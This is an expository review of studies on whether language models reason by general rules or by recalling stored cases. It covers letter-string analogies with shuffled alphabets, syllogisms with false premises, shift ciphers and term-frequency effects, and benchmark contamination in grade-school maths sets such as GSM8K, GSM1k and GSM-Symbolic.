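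In one problem from the later stages of the dispute, the alphabet is shuffled so that it begins x y l k w b f z t n and has q a h v g m in places 13 to 18. The solver is told that q a h v changes to q a h m, and must work out what k w b f changes to.

| | Letters | Positions in the shuffled alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example, before | q a h v | 13, 14, 15, 16 |
| Example, after | q a h m | 13, 14, 15, 18 |
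| Question | k w b f | 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Answer | k w b t | 4, 5, 6, 9 |

The last letter moves two places forward in the changed alphabet, so f becomes t. Wrong answers can show what mistake a solver made. Someone who answers k w b z has understood that the last letter moves forward but has moved it one place instead of two. Someone who answers k w b h has moved f two places in the ordinary alphabet. Someone who answers k w b m has followed the less abstract rule of copying the new letter.

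Across all alphabets, the people in Lewis and Mitchell's study solved 75.3% of the problems, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-4 45.2% and GPT-3.5 35.0%. People did about equally well whether the alphabet was ordinary, shuffled or made of symbols, but the models did worse with shuffled letters and worse still with symbols. On comprehension checks, which asked for the letter before or after a given one, GPT-4 got at least 93% right in every kind of alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the models' decline as evidence that they lack a general ability to reason by analogy.

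In a sample of wrong answers, 39% of people's errors followed some other valid rule, as i j k e does, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. So people's score of 75.3% understates how often they found a workable rule.

### Is counting the problem?

In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) attributed the drop to a different skill, counting. A solver has to convert letters into positions in an unfamiliar list, and language models of the time were bad at counting items in a list. Models don't need to count in the ordinary alphabet because they have memorised its order.

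To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run short programs. They gave it the puzzles without any hint about positions or code. GPT-4 wrote programs that looked up where each letter stood, but it still had to find the rule itself. According to the published version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), its accuracy no longer differed significantly from that of the roughly 200 people they tested. Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the problems. The version with code solved only 22.5% when they told it not to run any, so the improvement came from the programs rather than from another difference between the versions. Chain of thought also helped, but GPT-4 still did much worse than the people.

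The 2024 preprint describes an earlier run in which GPT-4 with code got 50 of 120 problems wrong. Nine of those errors came from one type of problem, where it had to extend a sequence with a letter two places on. In these cases, GPT-4 assumed the step was one place instead of using code to measure it. Webb and colleagues also tried a newly shuffled alphabet, in case the original puzzles were in the training data, and got nearly the same results.

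A model can pass a comprehension check and still lack a skill that the task needs. GPT-4 passed Lewis and Mitchell's checks, which required it to name the neighbour of a given letter. To solve a puzzle, it must also work out how far apart two letters are. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 for distances of up to two places in either direction, it got 10.8% right, worse than random guessing within that range.

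*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) uses the term *auxiliary oversight* for assuming that a model which fails a test of some ability must lack that ability. A model may fail an analogy test because it cannot count, even if it can reason by analogy. The experiment with code is good evidence that counting was the problem here.

Webb and colleagues' result doesn't settle how GPT-4 finds the rule once it has the letters' positions. The programs turn an unfamiliar string of letters into 13, 14, 15, 16, and number sequences are common in training text. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by restating them in familiar terms, and that GPT-4 restated the problem without being told to. Both points are fair, but a system that relies on restating problems in familiar terms will fail when it can't do so. They also limit their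 conclusion to analogies and leave open whether models rely on retrieval in other kinds of reasoning, such as logic.

So GPT-4 seems to have memorised the order of the alphabet. Any rule-follower would need this short list of basic facts, much as column addition requires the single-digit sums. People have memorised the order too, but unlike GPT-4, they can use a new one almost as easily when it is printed in front of them.

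### Children and unfamiliar symbols

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) tested whether that difference appears in childhood. They gave five simple puzzles in each of three alphabets to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. The Greek alphabet was mostly new to the children, and the third "alphabet" was a list of keyboard symbols that nobody had seen in that order. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

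| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

GPT-4o beat the children by 23 points with the Latin alphabet and trailed them by 19 with symbols. A general lack of ability would have shown up with the Latin alphabet too.

Separate tests of the component skills only partly support the counting explanation. All four models could apply rules that only repeat a letter, whatever the alphabet, since repetition does not depend on order. They had trouble with symbols when a rule required the previous item or the one two places ahead. But Claude 3.5 was about equally good in all three alphabets when asked directly for neighbouring items, and its accuracy on the puzzles still dropped by 22 points from Latin to symbols, so it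 did not reliably use that skill inside the puzzles. Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for counting step by step, so the results describe what these models could do immediately and without tools.

### Harder puzzles and a moved blank

Lewis and Mitchell's second, larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), added complications to the letter puzzles, such as reversing the target string or inserting distracting letters. One complication cut people's accuracy from 75.4% to 35.8% and GPT-4's from 45.2% to 27.1%. With one complication, people also did substantially worse when the alphabet consisted of symbols, so they cope well with strange alphabets only when the problems are easy. With three complications, people and models scored so poorly in every alphabet that their accuracy could not fall much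 further.

The same study tested a puzzle to which the counting explanation does not apply. A digit matrix is a grid of three rows and three columns with one entry missing. In a simple case, the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank, and the answer is 6. Webb, Holyoak and Lu had invented the format for their original study, always with the blank at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random place in one version and replaced the digits with symbols in another. Average accuracy in per cent was:

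| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference, but the symbol version left out problems in which digits rise or fall, because symbols have no order. This fits the letter results, in which models handled unfamiliar symbols well as long as the rule did not depend on their order.

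Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by a third of the full scale. GPT-4 understood the format, since it correctly located the missing entry in all nine trials on a simple grid. It is also unlikely to have memorised the original grids, which were new. A more plausible reason for the drop is that the model can fill a blank in the last position by continuing the text, as it learned to do in pretraining, but cannot do this when the blank is in the middle. If so, the drop shows that the model relies on a familiar format, but not that it relies on particular remembered problems. Answer order also affected GPT-4. In the original study's data, it picked the better of two story analogies 89% of the time when the right answer came first and 61% when it came second.

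Lewis and Mitchell did not test chain of thought, tools or reasoning models, because the original claim was about solving problems immediately from a simple prompt. Their results are a sound reply to that claim, but they are weak evidence about models that count with a program or reason at length before answering.

### Do people and models get the same test?

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the researcher Andrew Lampinen's argument that comparisons between models and people can be uneven, because people often receive instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get only the question. Lewis and Mitchell's human participants saw a practice problem and its solution before they began, and the models did not. However, Lewis and Mitchell tried several prompts and reported results from the one that worked best for the models.

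To make the comparison fairer still, Stevenson and colleagues gave the models a worked example that the people did not get, and included the earlier puzzles and answers with each new puzzle so that the models could learn as they went. The models' accuracy still fell when the puzzles used symbols. Unequal practice therefore cannot fully explain the drop on the letter puzzles, but it may matter more for tasks such as base-9 addition, which most adults have never tried.

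Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do worse under changed rules if they had to hurry, but not if they had enough time to reason and revise. They draw on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, which is an underlying ability, and performance, which is how well someone uses that ability on a given occasion. On this view, people have the competence to cope with new conditions even when their performance suffers.

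They present this as a hypothesis and give no human scores for their own tasks. They also grant that their models may not have had enough chance to work through the questions, and point out that sixteen solved examples reduced the gap in base 9 without closing it. But the distinction between competence and performance applies to models too. If a person who needs pencil and paper to add in base 9 still counts as competent, it is hard to deny that GPT-4 is competent just because it needs a program to count letters. And without scores from people who have studied the same sixteen examples, we can't tell whether GPT-4's 88.4% in base 9 is worse than a person's score would be.

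### What a fair test must control

The best starting point is to compare two changed conditions that need the same number of steps but differ in how common they are, such as bases 8 and 9. This avoids the question of whether either is as hard as the default. The default version should also be neither trivial nor nearly impossible, because a gap can't appear if accuracy is already close to zero.

Comprehension checks have to test each skill the task uses, in the same form as the task uses it. For letter puzzles, experimenters should ask the model how far apart two letters are as well as which letter comes next. They can also remove the need to count by printing each letter's position beside it, in both the ordinary and the shuffled alphabet. If this closes the performance gap between the two alphabets, counting was the obstacle, but if the gap remains, the model is failing to find or apply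 the rule.

People and models should get the same instructions, examples and chances to practise, and the experimenter has to decide in advance whether both may use notes and tools. The way answers are collected also matters. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites work by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy showing that asking a model a question is not equivalent to measuring the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. A model may give the right answer the higher probability but fail to produce it in the required format, and a test that scores only the written reply would then count a formatting error as a reasoning failure.

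## Why do premises that contradict known facts lead models into errors?

One task in the study by Wu and colleagues tests reasoning from false premises such as "all corgis are reptiles". Whether a conclusion follows from its premises depends only on the form of the argument, so a model with a general rule of inference should do equally well whether the premises are true, false or meaningless. But models make more mistakes when the premises contradict what they learned in training. People also make more mistakes when premises contradict what they know, which makes this gap harder to interpret than the gap in base-9 arithmetic.

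### Valid arguments and true conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. The premises can be false. "All corgis are mammals, and all mammals are animals, so all corgis are animals" is valid. "All corgis are reptiles, and all reptiles are plants, so all corgis are plants" is also valid, because both arguments have the form "all A are B, and all B are C, so all A are C".

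An invalid argument can also have a true conclusion. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: all students read, and some readers write essays, so some students write essays. The conclusion does not follow, because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. The mistake is easier to see if the second premise is that some readers are professors and the conclusion is that some students are professors.

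| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All corgis are animals | All corgis are plants |
| Invalid | Some students write essays | Some students are professors |

These arguments are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. Someone who judged them only by whether the conclusion was believable would be right about the ones that conclude "all corgis are animals" and "some students are professors", and wrong about the other two. A content effect is a change in accuracy caused by how believable a problem's content is when its logical form stays the same. Belief bias is the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable, or invalid because it is not. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

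### GPT-4 with rewritten premises

Wu and colleagues took their problems from FOLIO, a collection of logic problems in everyday English whose premises mostly agree with common sense. The model must label a conclusion as necessarily true, necessarily false or neither. One of the researchers rewrote the premises of 81 problems to violate common sense, and another checked the result. The researchers prompted the model to assume no common sense or world knowledge. In the comprehension check, the model had to identify whether the original premise or the rewritten one was definitely true under the given premises.

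The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for direct answers and then with chain of thought.

| | Original premises | Rewritten premises | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 93.8 / 98.8 | 74.1 / 82.7 | 97.4 |
| PaLM-2 | 84.0 / 88.9 | 66.7 / 74.1 | 70.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.0 / 65.4 | 43.2 / 42.0 | 90.3 |
| Claude | 27.2 / 40.7 | 16.0 / 17.3 | 55.2 |

GPT-4 scored 16 points lower with false premises than with the original ones when it used chain of thought, and almost 20 points lower without it, although it nearly always accepted the false premise when asked about it directly. Claude's results are weak evidence about its logic, because it did poorly even with the original premises and was close to guessing when asked directly about the false ones.

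GPT-4's default score may overstate its logical ability because of how Wu and colleagues chose the 81 problems. They took every problem whose premises GPT-4 treated as true and whose correct answer matched GPT-4's prior judgement of the conclusion. GPT-4 could therefore have scored 100% on the original versions by ignoring the premises and repeating those judgements. Its 82.7% on the rewritten problems is a better guide to its logical ability, and is far above the one in three expected from guessing.

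Wu and colleagues also tested for the effect without rewriting any problems. For all 1,204 problems, they asked each model whether it considered the premises and the conclusion true, false or uncertain. They then used logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict which problems the model would solve. If a model relied only on logic, its beliefs would not help predict this. But all four models did better when they believed a larger share of the premises, and when the correct answer matched their belief about the conclusion. They did worse when they considered more of the premises false or uncertain. Most of these relationships were statistically significant. They are only correlations, and problems with believable premises may also be simpler. But they are consistent with the rewriting experiment, in which the same problems became harder after they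 were rewritten.

### People and models on the same problems

In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022 preprint), Lampinen and colleagues gave people and models newly written problems in three tasks. For each logical form, they wrote a version that fits ordinary beliefs ("ants are smaller than whales"), one that reverses them and one with nonsense words ("kleegs are smaller than feps"). The human data, described in the preprint's later version, came from 985 people in the UK who each answered one question from each task online in 2023. The main models were Google DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2, and GPT-3.5. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers, so the models did not reason in writing first.

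The simplest task was to complete a sentence such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…" with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". People and models were usually right, and whether the content was believable had no significant effect on the accuracy of either. When judging syllogisms, however, people and all the models were more accurate if the logically correct answer agreed with prior belief. Both erred mainly by accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

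The third task was the psychologist Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose D and 3, but nothing behind the 3 could break it. People usually do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

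Lampinen and colleagues required a choice of exactly two of four cards, so a random choice would be right one time in six. People as a group did not do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, beat chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. All the models did better with realistic rules, although for two of them the advantage was only marginally significant.

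People and models also tended to get the same syllogisms wrong. On the sentence-completion task and the syllogisms, models tended to be less confident about problems that people took longer to answer, even after the researchers accounted for the type of problem and whether the answer was correct. On the card puzzle, however, large models generally did better than people and less often made the typical human mistake of choosing the two cards that the rule mentions.

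### Asking about the facts first

Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025), in *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, tested 11 newer models on six sets of problems, using chain of thought and telling the models to ignore whether the premises were true. On valid arguments, the models averaged 72% when the conclusion agreed with known facts and 58% when it contradicted them.

This 14-point gap depends heavily on the problems. It was 27 points on one set of syllogisms, but the models' average gap was only about 4 points on CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 problems that Joishy and colleagues built to balance validity and believability. Four of the other sets had no labels for which conclusions were believable, so the researchers used the models' own judgements. The believable and unbelievable problems in those sets may therefore also differ in difficulty.

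The gap in CounterLogic also varied with the form of the argument. It was small for "if p then q; p; so q", but about 32 points for "p or q; not p; so q". Longer chains of reasoning did not widen the gap much, which Joishy and colleagues take as evidence that the models were not simply losing track of complicated problems. However, they added only true statements, so the longer problems had more steps but no more false statements for the model to accept.

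Their remedy, Flag & Reason, is to first ask the model whether the conclusion is factually correct. After the model has answered yes or no, they present the whole argument in a second message in the same conversation and ask whether the conclusion follows. Across all models and problem sets, this halved the gap to 7 points and raised accuracy by an average of 4 points. The table shows five models' results on valid syllogisms, in per cent.

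| | Believable, before | Unbelievable, before | Believable, after | Unbelievable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.4 | 76.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.8 | 65.9 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 96.5 | 49.3 | 94.2 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 91.7 | 91.8 | 76.1 |
| o3-mini | 89.7 | 89.7 | 93.8 | 92.4 |

The remedy almost eliminated errors in GPT-4o but made the small Llama model worse. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, had no gap on these syllogisms even without the remedy, but on FOLIO it scored 90.9% with believable conclusions and 76.1% with unbelievable ones.

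The right answer to every problem in this table is "yes", so a model could also have improved by saying yes more often. That cannot explain the whole effect, because GPT-4o's accuracy across all CounterLogic arguments rose from 78.9% to 84.3%, even though half of them are invalid. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, however, fell from 89.4% to 85.8%. Putting both questions into a single message brought no improvement on average.

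### When some stored facts are still needed

In a logic problem about corgis, a model can safely ignore everything it knows about them, but many questions about imaginary situations require it to ignore one fact and use another. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) gives the example "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The model has to set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A knowledge conflict is a clash like this between the prompt and what a model learned in training.

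GPT-4o and the "Thinking" version of GPT-5 answered yes-or-no questions about causes after being told to assume a statement was true. Guessing would be right half the time.

| The assumed statement | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats known facts | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90–100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60–75% |
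| Contradicts known facts | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High; GPT-5 almost perfect |

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 examples with written reasoning. Accuracy rose to about 90% when the statement added something new, but it rose only slightly when the statement contradicted known facts.

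GPT-5's results near 50% are surprising for such short questions, and the wording may be partly responsible. The model has to say whether one event would "logically" cause another, and the direct-answer prompt encourages it to extrapolate beyond what it has been told. Someone could reasonably accept that rain makes deserts expand and still doubt that more rain helps cacti, whereas the Eiffel Tower question has a much clearer answer.

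Yamin and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations, to rule out effects of the training that makes commercial models factual. The models learned individual facts, such as an invented equivalent of "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and were trained to combine two of them until they could do so for new pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions with a changed fact. The change affected the first of the two facts in a third of the questions, affected the second in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest, as in "If New York were in Canada, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?"

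The small models learned shortcuts. At first they repeated whatever entity the changed fact mentioned, which is the right answer when the change affects the second fact. Later they got better at changes to the first fact and worse at changes to the second. They never learned to ignore irrelevant changes reliably, although these made up a third of the examples. The same models quickly learned to write out the two steps of an ordinary question with 100% accuracy, so fine-tuning in general was not the problem.

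When the researchers instead included questions with changed facts in the original training, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest type. So transformers can learn when to override a fact, at least in a small invented world, but they have difficulty learning this afterwards from a narrow set of examples. The small models relied too much on the prompt, while the commercial models relied too much on stored facts. Yamin and colleagues suggest that training for factual accuracy explains this difference, but they did not test whether it does.

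### Findings that contradict intuition

Sometimes the surprising statement is true. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports 8,000 trials on 40 published findings about the effects of public policies, some of them the opposite of what most people would expect. Asking for a chain of thought multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 17.3 for obvious findings and by about 4.8 (0.278 × 17.3) for counter-intuitive ones. A model that was right half the time without a chain of thought would be right about 95% of the time on obvious findings with one, and about 83% of the time on counter-intuitive findings.

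The models' accuracy was unrelated to how often other researchers had cited a finding. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* interprets this as a sign that models have learned the relevant facts but fail to reason with them when a finding is counter-intuitive. The evidence for that is weak. Citations are a rough measure of how well a model has learned a finding, and a wrong answer may come from the often sensible expectation that a policy will have its usual effect. Rejecting a valid syllogism, by contrast, is always a logical error.

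### A missing rule or an interfering fact?

Models may have no general rule of inference and judge arguments by how plausible they sound, or they may have such a rule but stored facts interfere with it. Joishy and colleagues favour interference and compare it to a person's failure to suppress a belief.

Nonsense words make it possible to test logic separately from stored knowledge, because a model has no facts about kleegs and feps. Lampinen and colleagues found that the PaLM 2 models still distinguished valid from invalid syllogisms fairly well when the words were meaningless, so they had some grasp of logical form. GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla mostly called nonsense arguments valid whatever their form, as one would expect from models without a reliable rule. Joishy and colleagues replaced the nouns in syllogisms with random strings of letters and found that accuracy fell between the scores for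 believable and unbelievable arguments. Stored facts therefore seem to raise accuracy when they agree with the logic and lower it when they conflict, which means that high scores on familiar arguments overstate how well models can reason from form alone.

Flag & Reason is the best evidence for interference. Asking GPT-4o whether a conclusion is true raised its accuracy on valid but unbelievable syllogisms from 76.1% to 99.8%. The question contains no information about how syllogisms work, so GPT-4o must already have been able to do the logic. The question may have kept prior knowledge from interfering with the model's reasoning, or it may have clarified that whether a conclusion follows is separate from whether it is true. If the second explanation is right, some of the original errors came from misunderstanding the task.

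Interference from stored facts explains only some of the errors. On CounterLogic, the models averaged 84% on forms of argument without negation and 74% on forms with it, which suggests that they handle negation less well in general. The larger recent models probably have a rule that works for simple arguments but can be disrupted by stored facts. Older models, and recent ones on harder forms, may lack a reliable rule.

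Neither explanation requires the model to have memorised the solution to a similar problem. A model can reject "all corgis are plants" because it knows what corgis are, even if it has never seen an argument about them. False-premise errors are therefore weaker evidence of case-based reasoning than errors where the model gives the base-10 answer to a base-9 sum.

The human results also suggest that people can fail to apply a rule of inference they know, so a content effect in a model does not show that the model lacks the rule. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the card puzzles with arbitrary rules, although they presumably knew the logic.

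But the similarity does not prove that people and models reason in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned human errors from their training text. Alternatively, both may rely on belief because it usually works: most of what people encounter, and most of the text that models learn to predict, is believable. Training models on text with fewer human errors, or with more unbelievable but valid arguments, could help distinguish between these explanations.

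False premises also lead people into errors, so deciding whether a model has a weakness that people lack requires comparing it with people rather than with a perfect reasoner. In the simple letter puzzles, by contrast, shuffling the alphabet hardly affected people. On the card puzzle, models generally showed larger content effects than people but were also more accurate. Most people scored so close to chance with realistic rules that arbitrary ones could hardly lower their scores.

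## Do models do better on what was common in their training data?

If a model answers from stored cases, it should do better on questions whose contents were common in its training text, even when rarer questions are no harder. A model that applies one general rule should do about equally well on both. GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, which fits the first account, but Wu and colleagues could not count how often each base appeared in GPT-4's training text because that text is not public.

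### Frequent and rare numbers

One such text is the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents on which the research group EleutherAI trained its GPT-J and GPT-Neo models. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in it. They then gave GPT-J a few solved examples and asked it to add or multiply two numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50. Their measure was

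performance gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%.

With two solved examples, GPT-J got 35.9% of the multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 percentage points, and 88.2% of the additions, with a gap of 16.8 points. When the researchers ranked questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer, the gaps grew to 89.9 points for multiplication and 21.9 for addition.

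These gaps probably overstate the role of memory. Small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so a model that used the usual method but sometimes made mistakes would also do better on frequent numbers. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and accept that there may be other causes. Comparing neighbouring numbers removes most of the difference in difficulty. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. Difficulty alone can't easily explain that gap, but the researchers picked this single pair as an illustration.

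The effect disappeared on one task. After 16 examples, GPT-J converted decades to years with 100% accuracy for both rare and frequent numbers, probably because the task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number. When it converted years to months, which means multiplying by 12, it got 56.7% right, and the gap between frequent and rare numbers was 58.7 points. So the model could extend a rule to rarer numbers if the rule was simple enough.

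### One rule for 25 ciphers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, starting again at a after z. There are 25 possible shifts, and one rule decodes them all. If the letters are numbered from 1 to 26, the number of each decoded letter is the number of the coded letter minus the shift, plus 26 if the result is below 1. The table shows "fgnl" decoded with a shift of 13 and "efmk" with a shift of 12.

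| Step | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 | Letter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded with a shift of 13 | f (6) | g (7) | n (14) | l (12) |
| Subtract 13 | −7 | −6 | 1 | −1 |
| Coded with a shift of 12 | e (5) | f (6) | m (13) | k (11) |
| Subtract 12 | −7 | −6 | 1 | −1 |
| Add 26 if below 1 | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 |
| Decoded | s | t | a | y |

Shift ciphers differ only in the number to subtract when decoding. Yet a shift of 13, called rot-13, is over 100 times more common on the web than a shift of 12, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. Shifts of 1 and 3 often appear in tutorials. How common a shift is therefore has little to do with how much work it takes to decode, and *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) gives this as the main reason for studying memorisation with these ciphers.

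In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences encoded with each of the 25 shifts. The prompt named the shift and included an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about half with a shift of 13. It decoded 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with every other shift. The difficulty of the decoding procedure cannot explain why GPT-4 did so much worse with a shift of 2 than with a shift of 1 or 3. Asking for a chain of thought raised accuracy considerably, but GPT-4 still did better with the common shifts.

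Frequency does not fully predict accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues searched, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents. Rot-13 also has an advantage unrelated to frequency. Because 13 is half of 26, shifting forwards or backwards gives the same letter, so a model that shifts in the wrong direction still gets the right answer.

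GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorised whole coded messages, since the test sentences came from an online news service and few of them can have appeared in rot-13. It more likely memorised the 26 pairs of coded and plain letters for each common shift. In Hu and colleagues' terms, these pairs are unit rules, and a model that applies them to any message is following a rule, though a narrow one. When it answered directly, GPT-4 could not use the general rule that gives the pairs for other shifts.

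Sorting gave a similar result. GPT-4 put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order correctly but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which is mentioned about 150 times less often in web text. Sorting numbers served as a control, because ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending order, so sorting backwards is not difficult in itself.

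### Likely and unlikely answers

Accuracy also depended on how likely the decoded text was as English. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, and 13% when it was a jumble of words such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" When McCoy and colleagues changed one word of a sentence to an odd one, GPT-4 often changed it back, so that "a bridge of their owl" became "a bridge of their own". GPT-4 could hardly decode messages with a shift of 10, and it sometimes answered them with a famous quotation, such as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

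McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given the coded input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well a text fits the code, and the second how likely the text is in general. For a perfect decoder, only one text fits, so the second factor makes no difference. For a model that is unsure of some letters, several texts fit, and it usually picks the most ordinary one. It can do this without having stored a copy of any coded message. Someone reading smudged handwriting guesses at words in much the same way. GPT-4's preference for likely answers therefore shows that it decoded imperfectly, but is only weak evidence that it reasoned from memorised cases.

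### The same tests on a reasoning model

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks, including decoding with shifts of 13 and 12. Because scores near 100% could hide a difference, the researchers made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting it into alphabetical order than into reverse order. When the decoded text was less likely, it did better with a shift of 13 than with 12. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

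OpenAI hid the model's chain of thought but reported its length, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty. GPT-4 had correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time and from the second letters 3% of the time. o1-preview scored 100% and 99.9%, but it used far more tokens on the second letters. It also used far more for a shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, while the two versions of each of the other three tasks took about the same number. The extra tokens would make sense if o1-preview had a quick method for the common version but had to work out the rare one step by step. In that case, lack of exposure made some rare versions more laborious for o1-preview, but it could still do them.

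### School problems with new details

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. It became a standard benchmark, so its questions may have ended up in many models' training data. To test whether this inflated scores, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems of the same kind written by people. In 15 minutes, volunteers solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new ones were not harder.

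Models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but the leading models of mid-2024 showed little or no drop. Models that gave a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to drop more, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the questions. Memorisation raised Phi-2's score but cannot account for most of it, because the model lost 6% and still solved over half of the new problems.

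In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers to make 50 variants of each. In another version, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that doesn't affect the answer. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were rather small. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

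The table shows accuracy in per cent for six of the 25 models.

| | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The middle column is weak evidence for this. They write that accuracy falls for all models, but in their results o1-mini and Llama 3 improve slightly. They also found that changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing only the numbers. Both changes depart from any memorised wording, but new numbers also change the arithmetic, so some of the drop may come from harder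 sums.

There is also a statistical objection, because the original score rests on only 100 questions. If each counts as an independent trial, a score of 88% has a standard error of about 3 points, so Phi-3.5-mini's drop of 6 points could be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the original score as exact. A 2025 post by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, used a test that allows for uncertainty in both scores. Mirzadeh and colleagues now acknowledge that their results are not statistically significant under those assumptions, though they do not think that extensive testing adds much to their main point.

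Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open models using a method that lets difficulty vary by question. Performance changed significantly for only eight models. For five of those eight, the change was no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats. Długosz and colleagues also found that the new variants contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to Mirzadeh and colleagues' claim, and that this difference accounted for half of the remaining significant cases. The non-significant results don't rule out a drop, and most models did score lower on the variants. But all the models were tested on the same 100 templates, so the larger numbers could have lowered all their scores.

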